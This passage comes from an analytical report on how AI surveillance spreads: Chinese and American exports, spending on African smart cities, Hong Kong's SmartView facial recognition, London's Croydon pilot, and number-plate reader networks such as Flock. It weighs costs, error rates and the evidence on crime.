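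Regime type matters more for the choice of supplier. Compared with its sales of other advanced products, China's sales of surveillance AI tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies by 22 points (standard error 10). The figure for the United States is −1.5 points, indistinguishable from zero. Three of the 23 American firms in the data have announced bans on some of these sales, the earliest in 2018, but the bans don't explain the difference between the two countries. In deals struck before 2018, the Chinese tilt is somewhat smaller, at 17 points, and American sales lean clearly towards mature democracies.

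The draft also links purchases to unrest, using a database of news reports about protests, violence, threats and other conflict. In autocracies and weak democracies, one standard deviation more unrest goes with a chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal in the same year that is 7 to 10 percentage points higher. For smart-city deals alone, the increase is 4 to 6 points. The pattern does not appear in mature democracies or in imports of American surveillance AI.

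Purchases did not rise in the years before unrest, which the researchers take as a sign that unrest causes the purchases. The evidence is suggestive at best. In the simplest version of the model, the effect is 1.8 times its standard error, short of the usual 5% test, and it only just passes once the model allows for separate trends in each country. Heavy news coverage of a country could also turn up more reports of unrest and more announcements of deals.

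Nairobi appears to fit the pattern, but it also shows why the timing is hard to interpret. The 2013 attack on the Westgate mall clearly sped up the 2014 contract, though Kenya had already held a tender for much the same system in 2012.

Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the AI caused the decline. They think it more likely that governments seeking tighter control both bought the AI and weakened elections. They also find a similar but less precisely estimated decline among buyers of American systems.

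All of these results count each deal equally, whatever its size, so a few cameras for a bridge may count as much as a national system. The researchers know the value of only about 5% of the deals, or roughly 80 contracts. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the rest. The data include only announced deals, and companies may be less likely to announce a deal when the customer is embarrassing. To allow for this, the researchers repeated their comparisons without American exports and got similar results. The study covers only exports, so it leaves out what Chinese and American police buy from firms in their own countries.

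### What 11 African governments paid

Spending is better documented in *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, which the Institute of Development Studies published in March 2026. Its editors, Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi, are digital-rights researchers, and the Open Society Foundation funded it, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026) reproduces the Institute's figures for each country. The last column is cost divided by the number of cameras.

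| Country | Cost | Smart cameras | Cost per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | $470 million | 10,000 | $47,000 |
| Mauritius | $456 million | 4,143 | $110,000 |
| Kenya | $219 million | 2,000 | $110,000 |
| Zambia | $210 million | 1,600 | $131,000 |
| Uganda | $189 million | 5,000 | $38,000 |
| Senegal | $167 million | 500 | $334,000 |
| Mozambique | $147 million | 450 | $327,000 |
| Egypt | $58 million | 6,000 | $10,000 |
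| Zimbabwe | $10 million | unknown | unknown |
| Algeria | unknown | 5,000 | unknown |
| Rwanda | unknown | 849 | unknown |

The study's figures add up to 35,542 cameras and $1.93 billion in costs, although its headline total is "at least $2.1 billion". It also gives an average of $240 million per country, which would come to $2.6 billion for 11 countries. That average fits only if Algeria, Rwanda and Zimbabwe are excluded, which gives $239.5 million.

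The individual figures are also rough. The Institute of Development Studies reported in 2023 that Zambia had spent over $250 million on safe cities, $40 million more than the newer table lists. Real totals are probably higher, because governments keep some of this spending secret and, according to Inter Press Service, the public accounts were incomplete even for the nine countries with figures.

Even so, the differences in cost per camera are too large to be noise. The average is about $65,000 across the eight countries with figures for both total cost and number of cameras, and Senegal paid 35 times as much per camera as Egypt. A street camera costs far less than $334,000, so most of the money must pay for other things.

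Egypt's total spending per camera allows a rough estimate of the cameras' share of spending elsewhere. At that rate, Kenya's 2,000 cameras would have cost about $19 million, or 9% of its $219 million. The same calculation for Senegal gives 3%. Kenya's contract included radios, base stations, links to police stations, the command centre and years of maintenance, which can account for much of the rest. Differences in what each country's accounts include may also explain part of the gap.

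Safe-city spending goes largely to the record and connect stages, and to police communications that have nothing to do with AI, which affects any ranking of layers by money. Governments pay for the expensive parts, the network and the command centre, first. They can then add cameras or software without buying those parts again, as Kenya did in 2018.

Population doesn't explain the pattern of spending either. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, spent roughly $350 per person, while Nigeria spent around $2.

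### How a tied loan works

Few of these governments could easily pay such sums up front. In a tied loan, a bank in the supplier's country lends the purchase price on condition that the borrower buys from that country's firms. Semafor gives the example of a $250 million loan from China Eximbank, a state bank that finances exports, for Hikvision cameras and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. The borrower repays over many years, usually at a low interest rate.

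Suppose the loan runs for 20 years at 2%, and the government would otherwise have to borrow at 7%. Equal yearly payments come to $15.3 million. Discounted at 7%, they are worth $162 million today, so the government gets the system for $88 million less than its $250 million price.

But firms from other countries can't bid, so the price may be too high. If an open tender would have produced the same system for less than $162 million, the government would have done better to hold one and borrow at 7%. The financing for Kenya's 2012 tender limited the competition to Chinese firms, and officials cancelled the tender over the price.

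Under the contract that Kenya did sign, Safaricom would fund the construction itself, according to Nation's *Sh14bn Safaricom deal to boost war on terror*. The Fast Mode's *Safaricom Secures Contract from Government of Kenya to Build Security Surveillance System* reported that the government would pay nothing for the first year of operation and then annual instalments from 2016. Part of the payment was radio spectrum, which Safaricom could also use for its commercial 4G service. Business Daily's *Safaricom gets Sh7.5 billion payout for security network job* reported that the treasury's first instalment covered about half the price.

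Safaricom let the government have the system before paying for it, as a Chinese bank does with a tied loan. A government can defer payment through either a cheap foreign loan or a rich local phone company.

### Do suppliers push, or do buyers ask?

One explanation for the spread is that China pushes the technology abroad, and it has the means to do so. Apart from the loans, Huawei runs a financing programme for smart cities, and Chinese officials have promoted a "Digital Silk Road" of technology projects since 2015. Chinese police forces are also large customers. Beraja and colleagues found in earlier work that firms that won police contracts in China gained access to government data for training their software and became more likely to export.

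The other explanation is that governments seek out these systems. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) points to the price and availability of Chinese products, gaps in infrastructure and local security threats. Jili also stresses local demand, and cites research that found regime type to be a poor predictor of whether a country bought the systems. That finding agrees with the trade data when they are measured in absolute terms.

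Beraja and colleagues tested one version of the supplier explanation, that Chinese money drives adoption, by checking whether countries that receive more Chinese aid buy more Chinese surveillance AI. They found no sign of this. One standard deviation more aid was associated with a change of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of a deal, and the tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies stayed almost the same. But the standard error was 5 points, so they could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. They also measured aid in general, which may not show whether a country received a loan specifically for surveillance cameras.

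Another of their comparisons supports the demand explanation. In autocracies and weak democracies, imports of Chinese weapons rise in years of unrest much as surveillance imports do, but Chinese investment in construction doesn't change. If China were simply paying more attention to troubled countries, construction investment should rise too.

Nairobi is a similar case. Kenya wanted a system in 2012, lost the Chinese financing when the tender collapsed, and bought one anyway two years later, before China launched the Digital Silk Road. Kenya bought because it wanted a system, and Huawei's presence in the market helped determine which one it got. Finance mattered more elsewhere in Kenya. FES, a German political foundation, cites reports that Huawei's data centre at Konza, a planned smart city, came with a Chinese concessional loan.

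Governments sometimes buy surveillance systems for reasons other than protection from crime or terrorism. Inter Press Service reports that Zambia and Senegal bought systems although neither faces a terrorist threat or a serious crime problem, and that Mozambique placed cameras where support for the opposition is concentrated. EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* attributes the growth of surveillance in Kenya less to crime than to a particular vision of the digital city, which is roughly what others call prestige. A minister may well have all of these motives at once, but a public contract will usually mention only crime and terrorism.

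The range of suppliers is another reason to doubt that Chinese policy explains everything. Chinese firms supplied all 11 countries in the 2026 study, the South China Morning Post reported. South Korean and Russian firms each supplied three, firms from the United Arab Emirates supplied two, and firms from the United States, Israel, France, Spain, Iran and Japan each supplied one. An earlier study by the same institute, the Institute of Development Studies, covered a wider set of tools, including phone and internet interception. The institute's *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance* (2023) lists American, British, Chinese, European and Israeli companies among the suppliers to Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. China's lead is clearest in smart-city surveillance, the one kind that needs thousands of cameras, a new network and a large loan.

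## How does AI reach cameras that cities already own?

A city that already has cameras, a network and a command centre often needs only a software licence to add AI surveillance, and sometimes an administrator only has to switch on a function. These upgrades move the city layer from the "record" and "connect" stages to the "analyse" and "identify" stages.

### The upgrade path

Older street cameras send an analogue signal down a cable to a recorder in a cabinet or control room, and an officer who wants the footage has to go there and copy it. Networking these cameras always requires new hardware. The city replaces them with digital ones or fits encoders, small boxes that convert the old signal, and then lays fibre or rents mobile connections to a central store.

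Software can analyse the video on a server or in the camera itself. A server can analyse video from cameras of almost any age, so the city buys processors and, typically, a software licence for each camera it connects. In-camera analysis needs a chip that many older cameras lack. If a camera has the chip, the city may only have to enable the function.

Face data takes up far less space than video. A camera that streams at 4 megabits per second, a plausible rate for high-definition video, produces 43 gigabytes a day. If 5,000 people walk past it and each face template takes two kilobytes, as in the *City Sentinel* prototype, a day's templates take up 10 megabytes, about 1/4,000 of the space the video needs. A police force can therefore keep face data long after deleting the video.

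Searching footage by typed description is the newest step. It relies on a model trained on captioned pictures, which converts images and sentences into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to a picture and a sentence that describes it. OpenAI released an influential model of this type, CLIP, in 2021. The search software stores a list for each person or vehicle in the footage. When an officer types "man in a yellow raincoat pushing a bicycle", the software converts the description into a list too and ranks the stored lists by cosine similarity, which face matching also uses. Hikvision began selling recorders with typed search in 2025.

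Older video analysis could find only what its developers had trained it to find, such as a red car or a person crossing a line. Typed search accepts descriptions that nobody planned for, such as "people holding placards". But it ranks footage by how well it matches the description, so there is always a top result, even if nobody fits. It can also confuse a red coat and a blue bag with a blue coat and a red bag.

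Larger models that process images and text together can answer questions about a whole scene, but they cost more to run. One frame a second from each of 10,000 cameras makes 864 million frames a day. At a hypothetical price of a hundredth of a cent per frame, analysing them all would cost about $86,000 a day, while analysing one frame a minute from each camera would cost about $1,400. Cities will probably use these models first on footage that cheaper software has already picked out. There is still little public evidence of how well they work on police networks. The head of London's Metropolitan Police, Mark Rowley, plans to expand AI analysis of CCTV footage, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

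| Step | New equipment | Licence or setting |
|---|---|---|
| Networking recorded video | Encoders or digital cameras, fibre, storage | Video management software |
| Analysis on a server | Processors | Usually a licence per camera |
| Analysis in the camera | None if the camera has the chip | A function to switch on |
| Search by typed description | Processors or a new recorder | Search software |

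China was the first country to follow this path on a very large scale. Its Ministry of Public Security began the Skynet programme in 2005, mainly in cities. In 2015 the government set a target of covering key public places with linked cameras by 2020, and a second programme, Sharp Eyes, extended camera coverage to villages. Much of this work involved recording footage and connecting cameras, and police added face recognition as the software improved in the second half of the 2010s.

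### The arithmetic of watching

Suppose a city has 10,000 cameras and one person can watch 16 feeds. Watching them all around the clock takes 625 people at a time, or 1,875 a day over three shifts. If each person works 220 days a year, the city has to employ about 3,100. It would actually need more, since nobody can watch 16 feeds closely for eight hours. Few cities would pay for this, so most footage goes unwatched unless someone reports a crime.

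Searching footage afterwards is also slow. If a robber may have passed any of 200 cameras within three hours, detectives have 600 hours of video to search. At four times speed, one person would need 150 hours, or about four working weeks. Software that has already stored a template for each face can rank possible matches in seconds or minutes. Leung Ming-leung, a senior Hong Kong police officer, described the technology as adding "thousands of eyes" to the force, according to the newspaper The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026).

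In Hong Kong, the software mostly does watching that nobody did before. The police camera network, SmartView, should grow to about 60,000 cameras by 2028, which would take 11,250 watchers a day on the same assumptions. But the police expect to save staff time worth only HK$19.7 million a year from 2028, according to the government's funding paper, the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the “SmartView” programme* (2026). At an assumed HK$500,000 per officer, that is the pay of about 40 people. Over 11 years the savings cover 3% of the project's cost, and the police will cut no posts, because the time saved is spread in small amounts across many people's days.

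People still have to decide whose face to look for, check each match and go out to find the person. Hong Kong's police told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that officers would review whatever the system flags and use other investigative methods before acting (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). An alert is of little use if nobody can follow it up, so the number of available officers still limits how far a city can get into the enforce stage.

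### Hong Kong switches on facial recognition

SmartView began in April 2024. That July, when the pilot had 15 cameras, the security secretary, Chris Tang, was already planning facial recognition (Ma, *Minister*, 2024). A year later, RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025) reported that the police were aiming for the end of 2025 and said they could activate it once the back-end systems were ready. They missed that date, and Cheng's *Hong Kong aims to add facial recognition to public CCTVs this year* reported that the force still had legal and technical issues to resolve.

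Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026) reports that police activated facial recognition on 16 November 2026. That was 28 months after Tang announced it. In both Hong Kong and Nairobi, face matching came years after the first cameras, although both governments had intended it from the start.

By the end of 2025, Hong Kong police had installed about 5,000 cameras and connected about 6,000 belonging to other departments and organisations, so others had bought more than half of the network's cameras. News reports put the network at either 5,000 or more than 10,000 cameras, depending on whether they include the connected ones. The police force's *SmartView* page lists the MTR Corporation, which runs the metro, among its partners. The funding paper lists cameras in tunnels, public housing estates, sports venues, the airport and border crossings as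 candidates for the next phases.

*Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local press reports by the anoni.net community, relays a police statement that the first shopping centres could also join by the end of 2026. According to the digest, officers have had to visit a mall and complete paperwork to obtain its footage, but will be able to view it from their offices once the mall is connected. The paperwork was a nuisance for detectives, but it also meant that they needed a reason to request footage.

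Software is a small part of the budget. The next two phases should cost HK$4.07 billion (about $520 million) to build, with 32% going to fibre connections, 24% to implementation services, 22% to hardware and 9% to software. The AI share is uncertain because services probably include some of the work of building the analysis system, and hardware probably includes its processors. If the project adds about 55,500 cameras, the cost per camera is about $9,400, close to Egypt's figure and far below Senegal's $334,000.

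Facial recognition will not run on every camera all the time. According to the digest, a superintendent said that police lack the computing resources for this but can choose certain cameras for round-the-clock analysis. Officers can search stored footage for a face, or ask for an alert when a particular person appears. In an October trial, they entered a photograph of a missing person in their eighties and found the person within an hour and a half of the report. An officer of inspector rank or above must approve each use. Buying more processors could ease the computing limit, and changing an internal rule could loosen the approval requirement, without any change to the cameras.

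The police keep footage for up to 31 days and facial recognition data for up to 180. Press accounts differ on whether that data includes pictures of faces or only times and places. It is also unclear from them whether the data covers everyone whose face the software has processed or only people officers searched for. If it covers everyone, police could reconstruct a person's movements five months after the video was deleted.

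### Functions that come with the camera

Some British councils have acquired cameras that include facial recognition as one of many features. Suppliers also market these cameras for detecting weapons, aggressive behaviour and trespass, and the buyer chooses which functions to turn on. Freedom of information requests reported in Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) showed that Preston had enabled facial recognition on 130 cameras and North Tyneside on 193. Neither council consulted the public first.

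These two councils use facial recognition differently. North Tyneside runs watchlists on all 193 cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police, so its whole network reaches the identify stage. Preston told Liberty Investigates that it has a watchlist on one indoor camera, in a council contact centre, for people banned from the town hall. Its other cameras may process faces, but according to the council they have no watchlist to compare them with. Counting "facial recognition cameras" would make the two councils look nearly equal.

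Even the cameras' owners can give unreliable answers. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire councils told Comparitech that they used facial recognition, then told Liberty Investigates that they didn't. Perhaps someone had confused having the feature with using it. Announcements can also mislead. In September 2025, the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham announced live facial recognition at ten busy sites, but the cameras were still not operating in August 2026.

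Dallas police are buying more AI cameras equipped with facial recognition, but a department representative says they don't plan to use it (Wood, 2026, *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*). Dallas therefore belongs at the analyse stage for now. A later police chief could presumably reverse the decision without buying new cameras, so residents depend on a policy and on being able to check that the police follow it.

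### What the Croydon cameras produced

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran facial recognition in Croydon, south London, from cameras mounted on existing lampposts and other street furniture instead of the usual vans. The pilot reused the city's poles but not its old cameras. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026), officers ran 24 operations and made 173 arrests while more than 470,000 people passed. This works out to about one arrest for every 2,700 passers-by, with people who passed more than once counted each time.

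One arrest every 35 minutes implies about 101 hours of operation, or four hours each time, so the cameras were on for about 2% of the six months. The force activates them only when officers are present to respond, and it draws up a new watchlist for each operation. Fixed cameras free the vans for use elsewhere, but they still need a team in the street.

The Metropolitan Police's deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), gives more detail for the pilot's last three months. Over 12 deployments in North End, Croydon's main shopping street, the system scanned about 262,000 faces and produced 161 alerts. About 55% of the alerts led to an arrest, with 89 people arrested. Police took some other action in 14 cases and recorded no action in 57, and one alert was false.

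Many of the other alerts were presumably for people officers only wanted to check on, such as registered sex offenders who turned out to be obeying court orders. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most people flagged across London in the year to September 2025 were not wanted for arrest. Nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised, because the log covers only alerts.

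Outsiders also can't work out the cost of each arrest. Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, complains in the critique *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the force doesn't disclose the true cost of deployments. Without that figure, outsiders can't compare the pilot with 24 ordinary operations by the same officers.

In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced that it would expand its use of live facial recognition (LFR), with static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year and a wider rollout across London from 2027. Officers will be able to move the cameras as crime patterns change, according to the force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026).

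### False alarms in a large crowd

One false alert in 470,000 faces is a rate of 0.0002%, but the same error makes up 0.6% of the alerts in the deployment log. The first figure is useful to a shopper who may want to know the chance of being wrongly flagged, and the second to an officer who needs to know the chance that an alert is wrong.

The officer's figure depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If f is the number of false alerts per passer-by and w the number of correct ones, then:

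share of alerts that are false = f / (f + w)

At Croydon's rates, a million passers-by would produce about 610 correct alerts and two false ones, so about 0.3% of alerts would be false. If the same cameras were in places where wanted people were 100 times rarer, they would produce about six correct alerts and still two false ones, so roughly a quarter of alerts would be false. Moving from crime hotspots to a whole city is therefore likely to make each alert less trustworthy, even if the software is just as accurate.

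Scanning more faces also produces more errors. If 60,000 cameras each scanned 5,000 faces a day, they would compare 300 million faces with the watchlist. At Croydon's rate, that would produce about 640 false alerts a day. This is a hypothetical maximum for Hong Kong, whose police don't plan continuous matching everywhere. The number of false alerts also depends on the size of the watchlist. Croydon's usually held about 17,000 pictures, so a search for one missing person would produce about a 17,000th as many false alerts, or one a month.

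Croydon's rate is uncertain because it rests on a single false alert. Even if the true rate were more than five times higher, a pilot of this size would produce one or no false alerts about 3% of the time. Police also classed three of the 161 alerts in the log as true without confirming them. The result applies only to this software at its threshold of 0.64. The product that the National Physical Laboratory tested at threshold 55, with a watchlist of similar length, would have produced about 80 false alerts in the same crowd.

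London's wider record is good by these measures and has improved. SE Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% to 0.56% between 2020 and 2025, though these figures make sense only as shares of alerts. But eight of the ten false alerts in the force's 2025 report involved Black people. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force says that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

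Whether chance could explain the racial imbalance in the errors depends on who walked past. If half the crowd was Black, eight or more of the ten errors would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.2% if 30% of the crowd was Black. A proper test needs the make-up of the crowd and the watchlist as well as the ten errors.

Errors also affect the people flagged to different degrees. According to police, the stop in Croydon was brief. Officers held another Londoner, Thompson, for 30 minutes, asked for fingerprint scans and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown several identity documents.

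### Evidence on crime

Even a system that finds wanted people reliably may not reduce crime. The best general evidence comes from a 2019 systematic review of ordinary CCTV, in which the criminologist Eric Piza and three colleagues pooled 76 evaluations. They found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with areas without them. The effect was clearest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Schemes with active monitoring did better than those that only recorded, which somewhat supports the case for AI, since software makes monitoring cheaper. But most of the evaluations came from Britain and the United States, and they tested cameras that people watched.

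The Metropolitan Police say crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell by 21%. Arresting 173 wanted people may well have prevented some crimes, but the announcement gives no figure for a similar area without the cameras. If crime there had fallen by 8%, the pilot could account for only about 2.5 percentage points of the drop. The pilot also put extra officers on the street, so even a good comparison area wouldn't separate the effect of the software from that of the police.

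Hong Kong police credit SmartView with helping to solve 899 cases by January 2026 and 2,192 by the end of October. The monthly average rose from about 41 to 144. Nearly all of these cases were solved before facial recognition went live, so they are evidence for networked cameras, number-plate recognition and ordinary searching. The figures don't show whether SmartView prevented crime or how many of the cases detectives would have solved anyway.

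Evidence from poorer countries is weaker still. Lahore's police built a network of about 8,000 cameras. Comparing the city's crime before and after can't isolate the effect of a network that large, because policing, the economy and people's willingness to report crimes all change over the same years. The Institute of Development Studies found no compelling evidence that such systems had reduced crime in the 11 African countries that spent about $2 billion on them. The cameras may not work, or nobody may have measured their effect properly, but either way these governments bought them without good evidence that they would make people safer.

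## How far has it spread through roads, stations and borders?

In Nairobi, police could trace cars by their plates three years before they could match faces. Plate reading also came first in Britain, where the gap was longer. Home Office scientists tested a plate reader linked to a list of wanted vehicles in 1982. Two decades later, around the time London's congestion charge began, Statewatch's *Surveillance role for traffic cameras* named only two places in Britain using face recognition, Newham and Birmingham. On these dates, roads reached the identify stage well before city squares. The number of countries using each technology is harder to compare, because the Carnegie index has no category for plate reading.

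### From the Dartford Tunnel to a national database

Accounts of the early years of number plate readers differ. Geoffrey Hill, an engineer who helped develop commercial versions, writes in Traffic Technology Today that the Home Office's police research branch invented the technology in 1976 and had working prototypes by 1979, with trials at the Dartford Tunnel, east of London. The Home Office progress report *Automatic number plate reader project* (1978), held by the National Archives, shows that work was under way by that year.

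The tunnel trial probably came later than Hill implies. *What's Wrong with ANPR?* (2013), a history by the campaign group No CCTV, quotes the police inspectorate's report for 1980, which describes a prototype still under construction. It also quotes a 1984 report to the Greater London Council, which dates the Dartford trial to July–October 1982.

The Home Office then put a number plate reader on a bridge over the M1 motorway. A freedom of information notice, *Automated Number Plate Recognition (ANPR) technology in the 1980s* (2012), dates this experiment to 1982–1984, while a 1986 book quoted by No CCTV says it ran until 1985. The prototype needed 15 seconds to check a car against a list from the Police National Computer. Officials said it worked but cost too much for wide use, and a crime prevention magazine put the price of a system at £60,000.

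The next step was the security cordon around the City of London, set up after IRA bombings. Potter (2004), in *Criminals are the bait for Big Fish*, dates plate reading there to 1997. But Statewatch's *UK* summarises a police magazine from the summer of 1997 that describes the system as four years old, and ANPR International's trade history, *The History of ANPR*, also gives 1993. The cordon dates from 1993, so some of these writers may have confused the start of the checkpoints with the start of plate reading. The system was working by mid-1997, when it could check 10,000 vehicles an hour.

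According to Potter, the City system scanned 75 million vehicles in its first three years and led to 1,200 arrests. That is one arrest for every 62,500 vehicles, compared with one for every 2,700 passers-by in the Croydon face recognition pilot. The City's readers scanned the same commuters every day, whereas Croydon's police chose a crime hotspot and switched the cameras on only when officers were there.

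Britain's national database of number-plate reads came later. ANPR International dates the national data centre to 1997, but that looks too early, since Statewatch reported that nine forces were still testing readers several years later. According to No CCTV, by 2012 the centre was receiving 18 million reads a day and held 11.2 billion. By January 2025 it was receiving more than 100 million a day. Police now keep each read for one year instead of two, but at that rate a year's reads would still total more than 36 billion.

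### Why vehicles were an easy target

Number plates are compulsory and easy for software to read, and the register of vehicle keepers existed before the cameras were introduced. Building an equivalent register of faces took decades of passport and custody photographs.

Road cameras also produce revenue. A hypothetical £20,000 camera that brings in £50 per fine would pay for itself after 400 fines, whereas a camera used only to find wanted people brings in no revenue. Britain approved an average-speed camera based on plate reading in 1999, and London used the technology to collect its congestion charge from 2003. Both systems reached the enforce stage because the operator could send the vehicle's keeper a penalty.

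Drivers also slow down when they are identified, even without a fine. During roadworks on the M20 motorway in 1993, Hill's firm timed each plate between two bridges and displayed speeding drivers' numbers on a roadside sign. The share of drivers exceeding the 50 mph limit fell from 36% to 17% within two weeks, although police could not yet prosecute anyone on this evidence.

Cameras bought for traffic can later serve the police. As Mayor of London, Boris Johnson gave the Metropolitan Police access to 1,300 of the transport authority's number plate cameras, so the force got a much larger network without installing new cameras. In 2004, police and the council in Bradford similarly attached 18 plate scanners to the city's 130 CCTV cameras. Traffic cameras can also be used for new purposes, as in Iran, which has used them to enforce its headscarf law.

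### How Flock's network works

In the United States, licence plate readers have spread mainly through local purchases. The leading supplier, Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, rents out solar-powered wireless cameras, so a town doesn't need trenches or fibre, the largest single cost in Hong Kong's expansion. Raleigh, North Carolina, pays about $75,000 a year, according to the city's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* Thousands of contracts this size can add up to a national network without anyone having to approve the network itself.

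*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, gives the best description of the sharing system. Each camera photographs every passing car, and Flock's software converts the picture into text in a central database. The text records the plate, the vehicle's make and colour, and details such as a roof rack, a bumper sticker or a broken window. An officer can search for a white van with a ladder rack without knowing its plate number. The software can also list vehicles that often travel near each other or that visited several places of interest.

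Each customer can keep its records to itself or let others search them, whether named agencies, agencies within a certain radius or state, or agencies nationwide. Shops and neighbourhood associations can pass their plate reads to the police but can't search police data. The digital-rights group EFF has documented more than 1,800 agencies with plate readers. At least 4,000 can search through Flock's network, so a department can reach the identify stage without owning a camera.

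Estimates of the size of Flock's camera network vary. Sherman (2026), in *The Staggering Number Of Flock Cameras That Dot US Highways*, counts 104,883 cameras in 49 states, the vast majority of them in cities. Seets (2026), in *What We Know*, also finds more than 100,000, using a volunteer-maintained map that presumably misses some. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) puts the number above 120,000. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* gives the same figure and reports about 20 billion scans a month. An earlier ACLU paper, from when Flock covered 1,400 cities, reported just over a billion scans a month.

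Twenty billion scans a month is about two a day for every person in the United States, and Britain's 100 million a day is about 1.5 per person. Britain's centralised police system and the many locally contracted systems in the United States therefore scan drivers at broadly similar rates.

Flock's growth has slowed, though. In December 2026 the company cut 391 jobs, 28% of its staff, according to Angell's *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). The Week's *Tools of surveillance* counts 21 bodies that dropped Flock, or began to drop it, in July 2026 alone.

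### Immigration and abortion searches

A shared database lets police in one state use cameras that voters in another state paid for. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that local officers were searching Flock's national network on behalf of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Stanley (2025) argues in *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* that this should have surprised nobody, because ICE was already using a competitor's license plate data in 2019. Reporters could identify the searches only because officers had entered words such as "ICE" as the reason for them.

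Washington state bars its police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement, but the University of Washington Center for Human Rights found that the US Border Patrol had searched the licence-plate records of at least 17 agencies there between May and August 2025. At least ten police departments had not explicitly authorised this. They may have ticked a box for national searches without realising what it allowed, or Flock, the plate-reader company, may have given the Border Patrol wider access. Flock said it had run a pilot programme and "communicated poorly", and it moved federal users into a separate category.

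The logs record searches but not results, so they can't show how many people immigration officers found this way. Such use could be widespread. *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE, and that their help can include Flock data.

The best-documented abortion case began in Johnson County, Texas, in 2025, when a man reported that his partner had taken pills to end a pregnancy. An official searched the network with the note "had an abortion, search for female". The first of two searches covered 17,684 cameras in 1,295 networks and went back one week, according to logs that EFF obtained. The cameras searched that May included some in Washington state, where abortion is legal. The sheriff said that deputies feared only for the woman's safety, but 404 Media's *Police Said They Surveilled Woman Who Had an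 Abortion for Her 'Safety.'* cites court records that describe a "death investigation" and show that police considered charging her.

Requiring officers to type a reason for each search is a weak safeguard. In one Missouri city, 85% of searches had a one-word explanation, and fewer than 3% were tied to a criminal case. The ACLU reports that officers got past a filter for forbidden searches by entering "investigation" or even "hehehe". Storing data for less time depends less on officers' honesty. In August 2026, Flock cut its default storage period from a month to a week, although agencies can still choose a longer one. According to the company's own figures, about 90% of searches already took place within a week of the plate being read, so the change should hinder investigators fairly little.

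### What police gain

Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025. Raleigh credits them with helping to clear 244 cases in about 18 months, at a cost of less than $500 a case in fees. As with Hong Kong's figures, neither number shows how many cases detectives would have solved without the cameras.

In City Journal, the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams describe comparing 216 agencies that installed fixed license plate readers with others that had none. They found that vehicle theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison group in the year after the first camera was installed. Other property crime did not fall by as much, which makes a general drop in crime a less likely explanation. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) says that the company supplied the installation data but did not fund the research.

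The results on solving thefts are weaker. The share of thefts that ended in an arrest rose by about 16%. For a department that had been clearing 8.2% of thefts, the national rate in 2023, that would mean clearing about 9.5%. The rise also began before departments switched the cameras on, probably because they often buy them as part of a wider push against car theft.

Earlier research found smaller effects. Two randomised trials of readers on patrol cars found no fall in theft, but they are weak evidence about fixed cameras, which monitor a road all day. In Charlotte, which had a large fixed network, the number of cameras in an area was almost unrelated to the number of cases solved. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) found no rise in that city's clearance rates either, though a trend in one city doesn't refute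 the larger study. A modest effect on car theft is plausible, but there is no good evidence yet for a broad effect on crime.

Police can also accuse the wrong person when a camera reads the plate correctly. In Colorado, a camera accurately recorded Chrisanna Elser's truck near the scene of a parcel theft, and an officer issued a summons on that basis without looking at the footage Elser offered. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against such searches, has documented at least 31 innocent drivers stopped after plate-reader errors. The cameras misread the plate in only about a third of those cases, and people caused most of the other errors, for example by entering the wrong number.

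### Checking a face against a passport

Airport face recognition gates take a picture of the traveller and compare it with the photograph stored on the passport's chip, which is easier than searching a crowd. Australia tried this on Qantas crew in 2002, and Britain opened its first gates to passengers at Manchester in 2008.

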